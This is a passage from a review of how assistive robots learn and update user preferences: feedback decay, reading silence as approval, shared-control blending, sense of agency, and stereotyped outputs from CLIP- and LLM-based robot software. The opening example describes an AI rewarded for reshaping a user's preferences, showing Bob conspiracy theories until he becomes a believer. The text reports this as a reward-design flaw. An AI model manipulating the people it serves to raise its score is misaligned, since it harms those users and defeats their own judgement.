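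In one mathematical model, the value of an outcome depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one is worth +100. Three in a row total +100, so an AI scored on the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him. A feeding arm trained only on its user's ratings would have a similar incentive to get the user used to plain food if that were easier than learning to handle sauce.

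Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes and make the later person miserable |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
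| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to make that choice |
| Every possible version, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

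An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can leave them worse off. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. It allows an AI to influence a person only if no version of that person would be worse off than without the AI. They concede that in many situations only doing nothing meets this condition. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a feeding arm, because a user who gets no help may go hungry or have to wait for a caregiver.

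Their analysis also shows a limit to asking again. If a system has already changed someone, that person may sincerely endorse the result, so retraining on fresh answers can preserve the influence instead of revealing it. A user who has lost the taste for hot sauce this way will confirm "prefers plain food" at every review. To detect such a change, a reviewer would have to check what the arm did before the answers shifted, and perhaps offer sauce for a few meals before asking again.

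Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves. Users could decide some of these cases in advance. Alice could say whether a later request should cancel her rule immediately, after a day's delay or only with a friend's agreement. She, rather than the manufacturer, would then decide how her rule could be cancelled, though this wouldn't prove that the earlier Alice was right.

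### Forgetting and reviewing the user model

The simplest way to keep a user model current is to drop old examples or give them less weight. Zhao and colleagues kept only the latest 300 examples in simulation and the latest 6,000 on the real arm, so examples of the expert's old method gradually disappeared. If an arm instead multiplies the weight of each answer by 0.97 after every meal, an answer loses half its weight in 23 meals, or about a week, and has 6 per cent left after a month.

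That rate might suit speed preferences, but it would be dangerous for a nut allergy that the user mentioned once. Forgetting by age also discards the arm's data on rare events, such as a soup the user eats once a month, and erases evidence that an old preference tends to return. Andriella and colleagues describe forgetting as useful in a robot's memory because it limits outdated assumptions and the amount of personal data the robot keeps, but the software still has to decide which information it can forget.

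One approach keeps separate estimates for different timescales. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes lasting preferences from short-term ones, which the robot infers from the recent order of events, and starts the short-term estimate from the lasting one. A tired user could then have a slow dinner without changing the arm's estimate of what they usually like. Another approach revises only the entry that the user contradicts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of preferences and can add new ones or correct old ones, such as a favourite drink that has changed. This leaves the allergy entry unchanged, but it works only if something prompts the correction.

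Scheduled reviews can prompt updates to what a robot has learned about a user. In an example from Andriella and colleagues, a robot gives cognitive training to older people with mild cognitive impairment, and therapists periodically check its user models for systematic errors and outdated assumptions. A therapist may notice a decline that the user doesn't report. But the checks take staff time and let another person see what the robot has inferred about the user's health.

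Reviewing every preference with the user would soon become a burden. The home robot in the earlier example had 12 kinds of job with 10 preferences for each, so it has 120 to keep current. If each has a 1 per cent chance of flipping per day and the robot has no other evidence, it must check each one about every 24 days. It would therefore ask at least five questions a day for as long as it is in the house, as often as it did when it was new.

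The robot can ask far fewer questions if most preferences are stable. Suppose 100 of the 120, such as where the cups go, have only a 0.1 per cent chance of flipping per day. The robot can then ask about each of these only once every 235 days or so, and the total falls from 35 questions a week to about nine. It could ask even fewer by focusing on choices where a wrong guess matters, and by checking related preferences when one answer has changed.

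## Whether people keep giving feedback over weeks and months

A robot that reviews its user model still needs someone to answer its questions. The home robot in the earlier example needs about nine answers a week. If its user replies to only a third of its questions, it has to ask about 27, and the extra questions may make the user less willing to reply. Keeping users at key decision points and asking only when needed both depend on people responding for as long as the robot runs.

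### Four reasons why feedback falls

A user may give fewer corrections because they use the robot less, because they no longer bother to respond, because they have stopped watching closely, or because the robot has improved. For a feeding arm, the number of corrections in a week is

meals × bites per meal × share of bites with a mistake × chance of noticing × chance of responding

Suppose the user eats 21 meals a week, each of 40 bites, and the arm makes a mistake in 10 per cent of bites. If the user notices 90 per cent of the mistakes and responds to half of those, the arm receives about 38 corrections a week. Halving any one of these five factors reduces this to about 19.

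The arm's log records how many meals and bites the arm served, so it can show a drop in use. It can't be used to tell the other three causes apart, because it includes mistakes only when someone reports them.

### Five months of teaching Cobot

One of the few records of feedback over months comes from a software agent. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, raising a topic or starting a word game called a roll call. Anyone could reward or punish it with a typed command. Playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker feedback.

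Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 responses from 254 users, so at most about one action in 20 received any feedback. Of those users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. One user, User M, gave 594 responses, nearly a fifth of the total.

The average reward fell over the five months, and so did the average amount of feedback of either kind. Isbell and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off for some users, while others stopped responding because Cobot already did what they wanted. They support the second explanation with two of the most dedicated trainers, who responded less often as Cobot learned their tastes. User M liked roll calls, and the policy learned for M chose them 99 per cent of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, which the policy for S chose 38 per cent of the time, compared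 with 11 per cent for random choice.

This explanation fits M well but S less well, because the policy for S still chose something else most of the time, and S may have grown tired of teaching. Lack of interest in Cobot itself probably does not explain the scarcity of feedback, since Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that it was one of the objects people there interacted with most.

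Most users gave Cobot so little feedback that the policy it learned for them stayed close to random. The researchers had expected people to lose interest unless their teaching had a clear effect, and partly for this reason gave each user a separate model. A home robot faces the same difficulty. If it needed 50 responses before it changed noticeably, only 15 of these 254 people would have seen a result.

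### Showing trainers how the learner is doing

People tend to give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, according to earlier research summarised in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues). *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a different display would keep people teaching. Over seven days, 51 volunteers trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program learned with TAMER, which treats ratings as fixed rewards.

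Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain it was about each move. Trainers with the performance chart gave 1.7 times as much feedback as those who saw only the game, and trainers with the uncertainty chart gave 3.9 times as much. But the programs trained with the uncertainty chart cleared the fewest lines per game, 645 on average, compared with 927 for the plain game and 1,242 for the performance chart. These differences in score could be due to chance.

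The way the software calculated uncertainty may explain why so much feedback helped so little:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ measure how much the current position differs from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. Once the trainer presses either key, the current position counts as the nearest one, so the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 1.2. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether the rating was right or wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers were trying to shrink the bar instead of improving the program's play. Among people who saw this chart, those who scored higher on empathy trained worse players, perhaps because they tried hardest to reduce the program's apparent uncertainty.

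A cruder tactic is to make the learner misbehave when feedback declines. Knox and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested this with students training programs to play Tetris. Across the whole group, misbehaviour didn't significantly increase feedback, and the programs learned less well. Among students whose programs played well, it seemed to draw somewhat more feedback, but the programs didn't play better as a result. The tactic would be unsuitable for a robot arm that feeds people.

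In another experiment, the researchers tested whether teachers give less feedback once a learner seems good enough. Some students knew they were teaching, while others thought they were criticising a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, so knowing that they were teaching did not in itself make people give less feedback. However, such a short session is only weak evidence about months of use.

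### How people react to a robot's questions

A robot can also ask for feedback directly. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach a humanoid robot simple concepts. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. Each person taught the robot under four conditions: it asked no questions, asked one after every example, asked only when it judged that the teaching was becoming uninformative, or asked only when the teacher invited questions.

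The robot's questions helped, since only six of the 24 people taught their concept exactly without them. People overestimated how much a robot that asked no questions had learned, which could lead them to stop teaching too early. When the robot did ask questions, they tended to underestimate its knowledge and keep teaching after it had finished learning. People are therefore unreliable judges of when a robot no longer needs feedback.

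Some participants felt bombarded when the robot asked a question after every example. Another found this "really easy because I didn't have to think", which is worrying if the robot relies on that person to notice mistakes. When participants had to choose between the two modes with fewer questions, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves. The rest preferred to let the robot decide when to ask, which took them less effort.

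Teachers often declined questions that would have taught the robot nothing, and some tested whether it had already learned the answer. This creates a problem for robots that review old preferences. After two months of slow bites, "Do you want the fork to move slowly?" seems to have an obvious answer, even though the user's preference may have changed. It would help if the robot explained why it was asking, for example, "You've chosen slow since March. Is that still right?"

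Each person taught the robot in a laboratory, so the experiment measured first reactions to its questions. It doesn't show whether people who enjoy answering a few questions at first will keep answering them over weeks or months.

### Robots in homes for weeks and months

Home studies have lasted longer, but they mostly measure use. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused or abandoned them. The researchers conclude that people keep a robot only if it is enjoyable and easy to use at first, and useful later.

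The same team's *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017) follows 21 participants through the six months. Their robot was Karotz, a 30-centimetre rabbit that gave news, weather reports and reminders. The team planned six interviews with each participant, 126 in total, but held 97. Some participants stopped using the robot before the end. The 29 missing interviews roughly indicate how much participation fell, although people can miss an interview for reasons other than having stopped using the robot.

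*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) found that users' opinions of the robot dropped at first and later rose. The researchers link the rise to growing familiarity, but opinions may also have risen partly because the people who liked the robot least had dropped out.

Two studies of autistic children suggest that engagement doesn't always decline within the first month. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019), each of 17 children aged three to seven had a robot at home for about a month. The robot set space-themed maths problems and adapted their difficulty and its own responses to each child. All the children were engaged for most of that time, and all improved at the skills it taught. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* describes a similar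 study in which 12 autistic children used a robot for 30 minutes a day. They stayed engaged for the whole month, and their caregivers reported less prompting over time.

The maths robot had an advantage over a feeding arm because it could use every answer a child gave to decide what to do next, so nobody had to stop and teach it. A feeding arm gets less information from a meal, since eating a bite doesn't show whether the user liked how the arm delivered it. Someone who can't eat without the arm will probably keep using it every day, but may stop telling it what to change.

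### Blind people deciding when to act

A user who leaves more to a robot may still be paying close attention. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) studied six blind people who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks, for about an hour each time. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves, move the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help.

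| Requests left to the robot, by participant | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Week 2 | 57.1% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Week 3 | 12.5% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.5% |

The average across the six people rose from 48 per cent in the first week to 77 per cent in the second and stayed there. They had practical reasons for letting the robot speak. P2 and P3 found that its voice carried better in a noisy crowd, and P4 disliked asking strangers for help. P1 preferred to act for himself when he could.

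The robot also alerted participants whenever something stopped it. They acted on about 46 per cent of these alerts in the first week, 39 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third, so their response rate did not steadily decline even though the number of alerts doubled. When they did nothing, they were often waiting on purpose. P2, for example, had learned that small movements back and forth meant the robot was looking for a way through, so she let it continue.

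Three visits are too few to show what happens once a guide robot becomes routine. The researchers also staged some of the obstacles, and the number of alerts depended on how busy the museum was. But the study shows why a robot shouldn't treat every drop in human input as a loss of interest.

### What a robot should infer from silence

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning, a method in which an expert watches a robot drive and takes over when necessary. The software treats the robot's behaviour as good enough whenever the expert leaves it alone, and treats a takeover as a sign that the robot had reached a bad position. It also learns from how the expert recovers. The robot learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving because it also learned from the much longer periods without intervention.

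This works if the expert is watching. Suppose a feeding arm starts carrying the fork over the user's mug of tea, where food may drop into it. The software initially gives this path a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable. It assumes that a user who objects will stop the arm on half the bites, and that one who doesn't mind will never stop it. After n bites without an intervention, the probability that the path is acceptable becomes

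1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

After ten bites, the arm estimates a 99.9 per cent probability that the user does not object. The user does object, but has been talking to a friend and facing away from the mug. The ten bites therefore carried no information, and the estimate should still be 50 per cent.

The software can allow for this by including a probability u that the user isn't watching at all during the meal:

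1 / (1 + u + (1 − u) × 0.5ⁿ)

The next table compares this with a user who always watches and one who misses 30 per cent of bites at random.

| Bites without an intervention | Always watching | Misses 30% of bites at random | 30% chance of not watching at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Occasional lapses in attention only slow the arm's learning, because the user still sees most of the bites. But if the user may have been inattentive for the whole meal, the estimate can never rise above 1 / 1.3 = 0.77, however long the silence lasts. Under the ask-or-act rule, if a bad path is ten times as bad as a question, the arm that assumes constant attention stops asking after four silent bites, while the arm that allows for inattention throughout the meal would still ask after 100.

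Reliable robots make inattention more likely. People tend to check a dependable machine too little, especially when something else needs their attention, and automation researchers call this complacency. If a feeding arm makes one mistake in 200 bites and serves 120 bites a day, its user would have to watch every bite for nearly two days, on average, to catch one mistake, and few people would do that instead of talking to someone at the table.

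Even attentive people use silence in different ways. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats, using buttons for reward and punishment. The first two studies recruited partly from dog-training communities. In 125 of 227 sessions, trainers usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after wrong ones, so a program that treated silence as approval would have misread more than half the sessions. Trainers usually punished wrong moves and stayed silent after correct ones in only six sessions. In a third study, with paid online workers, trainers usually responded to both correct and wrong moves in 446 of 519 sessions.

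Loftin and colleagues therefore propose that the software estimate each person's habits. Suppose one user praises 90 per cent of good bites but complains about only 10 per cent of bad ones. Silence is then nine times as likely after a bad bite as after a good one, so a single silence lowers the estimated probability that a bite was good from 50 per cent to 10. For a user with the opposite habits, the same silence raises it to 90. Trainers also changed their habits partway through 15 per cent of sessions in the first study. If a user stops praising good bites because they are now satisfied, software that still relies on their old habits will wrongly classify those bites as bad.

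Silence is probably better evidence of approval when the user would object by taking control, because someone who sees a car heading for a wall has a strong reason to act. Before counting silence as approval, a feeding arm should check for signs that the user saw the movement and could have objected. Pressing "ready" just before the bite is one such sign, though a user can do this out of habit. A camera could check where the user is looking, but it would record more about them during every meal.

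### What might keep feedback going

Hata and colleagues point out that very few studies follow people's use of assistive robots over time. Even fewer count feedback. Of the studies described above, only the Cobot study counted it for months, and its users were generally curious and technically skilled people in an online community. The remedies below are therefore reasonable proposals with little long-term evidence.

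The safest approach is to ask fewer questions and choose better moments for them. Cakmak and colleagues' results suggest letting users say when they are ready for questions. A feeding arm could save its routine questions for the end of the meal and ask three at most, interrupting a bite only if waiting could cause harm. This lets people eat mostly undisturbed, but a user who never invites questions will never review the user model, so the arm would still need permission to raise an important question.

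Teaching should also have a visible effect. If a user says that the fork stops too far away, the next bite should come closer, and the screen should show why. The Tetris experiments suggest showing people the result they care about, such as how many bites arrived the way they wanted, instead of the robot's uncertainty, which will fall whatever they answer. A display can still distort feedback if it makes people feel they have to please the robot.

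Occasional checks can help show why feedback has fallen. Suppose that in the first week a feeding arm asks its user about 20 randomly chosen bites, and the user finds fault with four, or 20 per cent. The user complains unprompted about 10 per cent of bites, so they report roughly half the faults. Three months later, they complain unprompted about only 1 per cent. If they find four faults in another 20 checks, the arm hasn't improved, and they now report only about one fault in 20. If they find none, the arm has probably improved, although one that still made mistakes in 14 per cent of bites would pass all 20 checks about one time in 20.

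These questions don't show whether the user missed the faults or saw them and said nothing. To find out, the arm could announce some of its checks before the bite ("Please watch this one") and compare the answers with those it gets when it asks only afterwards. If the user finds many more faults when they know a check is coming, they have probably stopped watching the other bites.

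## Whether continued involvement protects autonomy and reduces bias

Checks like these can show whether a user still corrects the robot, but not whether doing so benefits the user. Defenders of human-in-the-loop adaptation say that it preserves user autonomy and limits bias. Testing the claim about autonomy requires distinguishing three outcomes: feeling in control, having control over what the robot does, and keeping the skill and confidence to decide without the robot. A "faster" button on a feeding arm could make its user feel in control even if the button isn't connected to anything. A user who has forgotten about a working settings menu has control over the arm without feeling it. Most studies measure the feeling of control, which requires only a questionnaire.

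### Blending the user's commands with the robot's

In shared autonomy, software often combines the two sets of commands using a single number, α:

output = α × robot + (1 − α) × user

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software's command replaces theirs. Suppose a user pushes the joystick to the right while the software wants to move the fork straight ahead at the same speed. The fork moves 18 degrees away from the direction the user pushed when α = 0.25, 45 degrees when α = 0.5, and 72 degrees when α = 0.75.

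If the two directions differ by only 10 degrees, the fork can't stray more than 10 degrees from the user's push, even at α = 1. A robot that predicts its user well can therefore take over almost completely, and the user won't notice how little control they have until they change their mind.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how α affects people's sense of agency. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object and grasp it. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, and they controlled its speed, so α affected only its direction. In the first part, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. After certain grasps, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether they felt they controlled the arm's movement. The researchers measured performance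 by the length of the arm's path, counting shorter paths as better.

As α rose, ratings on all four statements fell and paths tended to get shorter. People tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route, with a moderate correlation of 0.52 between sense of agency and path length. That calculation treats five ratings from one person as if they came from five people. In some trials with a high α, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the participant's average rating was still above neutral.

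In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn at any time. They picked up a tall bottle and a golf ball balanced on a tee, in eight trials each. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3 per cent and at 0 in 4.7 per cent. The averages near 0.5 may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial and, in two thirds of trials, the setting never changed once the trial was under way. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. If so, the designer's choice of starting value influenced α more than many participants did.

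People also chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, even though high assistance had made them feel less in control. They may have decided that a golf ball wasn't worth the effort. People therefore sometimes accept feeling less in control, and a designer can't conclude from that feeling alone that a robot should help less.

Some people give up performance to keep control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them, and all of them settled on a form of assistance. According to Collier and colleagues, participants chose settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

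More automation doesn't always improve performance, either. *Control Modification of Grasp Force Covaries Agency and Performance* reports that gradually automating a person's grip lowered both their performance and their sense of agency. Participants' explicit ratings of agency didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect. Collier and colleagues also cite experiments in which automation increased people's sense of agency. The trade-off they found is therefore specific to one way of sharing control, in which the software adjusts each movement towards the software's own goal.

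### Teaching the robot instead of steering it

A user might also feel in control of a robot that acts alone, if they decided beforehand how it should act. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people about four imaginary versions of a household robot. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was under a paid professional's remote control, and the user steered the last one remotely. Participants rated each on six questions about such things as control, predictability and responsibility, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Their statistical model, leaving out a separate term for trust, is

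agency = 3.365 − 0.865 × alone − 1.996 × third party + 0.980 × alone × third party

"Alone" is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone steers it. "Third party" is 1 if someone other than the user programs or steers it. The manufacturer counts as the third party for the fully autonomous robot.

| Robot | Acts alone | Who programs or steers it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
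| Steered by the user | No | User | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | User | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered by a professional | No | Professional | 1.4 |

The last term in the formula means that the two losses overlap. If they added up, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.5, but the model predicts 1.5. Once someone else has decided what the robot does, it apparently matters little whether a program or a person carries out the decision. Part of the overlap may come from the scale, because the lowest possible rating was 1.

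The most important comparison is between the taught robot and the fully autonomous one. Both act alone, but the user decides how the taught robot behaves, while the manufacturer decides for the autonomous one. Teaching the robot raises the predicted rating for sense of agency by 1.0, and steering it all the time adds only another 0.9. Teaching therefore recovers just over half of the sense of agency that people lose when they use the manufacturer's autonomous robot instead of steering one themselves. These figures suggest that a user could get much of the benefit by teaching the robot well at the start and being able to revise the lesson, without the frequent approvals that people who want to protect user autonomy have often assumed are necessary.

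Yang and colleagues say that the taught robot "highly preserved" users' sense of agency, but this overstates a predicted score below the middle of the scale. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the description of the taught robot promised that it would follow the user's preferences and said that a dissatisfied user could take over with a controller. Participants may have valued the promise or the controller as much as the teaching.

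They were also a narrow group. Of the 21, 18 were women, all were between 18 and 34, and nearly all had some college education. The researchers recruited them at one American university, and none of them used the robots they rated. Someone whose robot has misunderstood three demonstrations in a row might not feel like the author of its behaviour, and that feeling could also fade after the manufacturer retrains the robot on data from thousands of other homes.

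Participants who trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which would raise the professionally steered robot's rating to 2.6, level with the taught robot's. When companies have remote operators control robots in people's homes, a familiar operator might therefore reduce the user's sense of agency much less than a stranger would.

How much control people wanted also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they favoured the two robots that act alone. For playing a board game with their mother or feeding the dog, they most often ranked the robot they could steer first. They overwhelmingly ranked it first for fetching medicines after surgery and making a snack for a child with allergies, where the fully autonomous robot came last. These answers fit the idea of reserving some decisions for the user better than a single rule for everything a robot does.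 But some participants gave the steerable robot a lower rank because they doubted that they could control it well, and a user with a severe motor impairment has stronger reasons for that doubt.

### What disabled users wanted to control

Collier and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. Studies with disabled participants are small, but they show more clearly which parts of a task people want to keep.

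Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, gave ten people with spinal cord injuries one or two hours a week with a robot arm for three weeks. Some moved the arm manually, command by command, and others supervised it in an autonomous mode. By the end, both modes took about the same time. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but its users weren't correspondingly more satisfied.

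*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), an earlier paper apparently on the same trial, gives more detail. Participants used the arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. In the autonomous mode, they clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. Afterwards, they rated how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.19 for manual control and 2.00 for the autonomous mode. With so few people, that difference isn't good evidence that participants preferred manual control, and the self-esteem scores were higher for the autonomous mode (1.90) than for manual control (1.70).

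Needing more clicks to finish the tasks correlated strongly with lower satisfaction in the autonomous group (−0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). People seem to forgive their own clumsiness more easily than a robot's. If that holds in larger groups, a robot that takes over a task has to do it much better than its user could, or the user will resent handing it over.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked the same question about robot-assisted feeding. Ten people with mobility impairments used a feeding arm in a laboratory, and eight others watched videos of it. In the mode with the least automation, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, how it approached the mouth, and when. Each of three other modes automated one of these choices. The researchers also made the arm fail on purpose so that people could judge automated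 mistakes.

They found no statistically significant difference between the modes, only trends towards people preferring more control even if it takes more effort. Other papers, including Collier and colleagues', nevertheless cite the study as evidence that people tend to have this preference. People did find the least automated mode harder work than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier. Automating just one of the three choices didn't noticeably reduce the effort, perhaps because the user still had to follow every bite on the screen.

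The participants' comments are more useful than the averages. One man wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, but added, "what I do want to control is the speed". Another preferred the robot to act alone unless it failed to pick up the food, and then ask him how to proceed. A participant who owned a robot arm with no automation said getting one piece of fruit to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. Having to direct every movement himself would greatly limit his say over his meals.

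In Nanavati and colleagues' trials, most of the six users rated the feeding arm above their caregivers for control and independence, on questions such as whether they got the next bite when they wanted it. This shows that a robot with many decision points can give people more control than they have now. It doesn't show that a robot with fewer decision points would give them less, because the trials compared the arm with human help.

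The man who used the arm at home wanted more control and less effort during the same meal. When bad lighting made the face detector unreliable, he didn't want the fork approaching his eyes by itself, so he steered it. Steering took many movements and tired him. He worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, so he could steer it with one button. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from being dependent on others at meals to needing only supervision. But he couldn't eat while working, as he had hoped to, because using the arm took too much of his attention.

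Power wheelchair users interviewed for *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* liked the idea of an arm that could take over when they were ill or got stuck, but they didn't want it in control all the time.

Across these studies, people were happiest to hand over steps that were tedious and had an obvious right answer. They wanted to keep choices about pace, what came near their face, and what to do after a failure. Few asked to approve every movement.

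### What the studies measured

None of these studies covers all three outcomes, and the evidence is thinnest on whether people keep their skills.

| Study | Feeling in control | Having control | Keeping skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | Four ratings of agency | Researchers set α, then participants did | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Six ratings of imaginary robots | Described, not tried | Not measured |
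| Kim and colleagues | Satisfaction ratings and interviews | Manual or autonomous mode | Speed and number of commands over three weeks |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Ratings of control over the meal | Four modes with different choices | Not measured |
| Nanavati and colleagues | Ratings of control and independence | Records of what users did, and a therapist's assessment | Not measured |

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring skill. Over the three weeks, people who controlled the arm manually got faster and needed fewer commands, while those in the autonomous mode mainly became more consistent. This improvement with practice gives some support to the worry that users who leave everything to a robot will be less able to take over. But skill with a robot arm is a small part of user autonomy. To find out whether a feeding arm weakens someone's ability to decide, researchers would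 have to let the arm make the decisions for several months, then return them to the person and see whether they still make them readily.

Users' impressions are also a poor guide to whether their feedback has any effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports experiments in which people corrected software whose accuracy stayed the same. In one experiment, participants who adjusted the boxes that the software drew around objects in pictures trusted it less and thought it less accurate than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling participants that the software was learning from them made no significant difference. Participants in all groups thought the software was getting worse.

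When the task was partly a matter of opinion, choosing the words that best showed what a text was about, correcting the software did no such harm to trust. People in every group thought the software was improving, although it wasn't. These experiments didn't involve robots, but they suggest a problem for personal preferences in particular. Someone who regularly tells a feeding arm how they like their food may come to believe that it is learning, whether or not it is. A log of which setting each answer changed would be better evidence of control than the user's impression.

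### Robots that act on stereotypes

The claim that human involvement reduces bias is harder to assess, because the best-known studies of biased robots did not include human feedback. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested robot software that used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. They gave a simulated robot blocks with photographs of faces and instructions such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. It acted anyway, and its choices followed stereotypes about race and gender. In one trial it packed a Black man's picture first and a white man's second. It was also less likely to recognise women and people of colour.

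*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, on decisions that a robot might make about people. Each prompt described a task and a person, such as "a blind person", and the researchers calculated the probability that the model gave to each possible action.

GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want a robot to stand far away. It rated blind and paralysed people as low-trust partners for factory work, and selected sad or pitying facial expressions for the robot to show them. Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.7 of rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people a high security risk. It also put the probability that a Black autistic man's office would be dirty at about 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for a white autistic man.

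Both models are now several generations old, so a robot built on a current model may discriminate more or less often than these figures suggest. The figures still show that prejudice can get into a robot's decisions simply because the software passes on a description of the person along with the task, and a care robot's user model will usually contain a diagnosis.

### What users and reviewers can correct

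Users can easily correct some of these mistakes. An autistic user who wants the robot closer can say so, and a blind user's partner might object to the pitying face. The remedy is the same as asking about hot sauce before the first meal.

Other mistakes stay hidden from the people they affect. Users can't object to a low trust score that never appears on a screen. They also may not recognise unfair treatment, because discrimination is a difference in how people are treated and each user sees only their own treatment. Suppose a hospital's guide robot stops 1.2 metres from autistic visitors and 0.8 metres from everyone else. No single visitor would find 1.2 metres strange, so only someone who compared many visitors' records would notice the pattern.

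A reviewer with access to those records could therefore catch what users miss, but only if the reviewer treats people equally. Imagine that the guide robot wrongly ignores 10 per cent of requests from most visitors and 20 per cent of requests from wheelchair users. A reviewer watches and puts some of these mistakes right:

| | Most visitors ignored | Wheelchair users ignored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
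| No review | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Reviewer corrects half of all mistakes | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Reviewer corrects 60% for most visitors, 30% for wheelchair users | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

In the last row, the review helps everyone, and the hospital could truthfully report fewer mistakes. But the gap is as wide as before, and wheelchair users go from twice as likely to be ignored to three and a half times as likely. Reviewers could cause this without being hostile if they find it harder to tell when a wheelchair user is asking for help.

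Reviewers also tire and get used to a robot. By her twelfth session, the student who taught the classroom robot was letting many of its suggestions through. If a robot is right about most people, a busy reviewer could easily start approving its decisions without checking them, and review would no longer protect the people it gets wrong.

### When the teachers are the source of the bias

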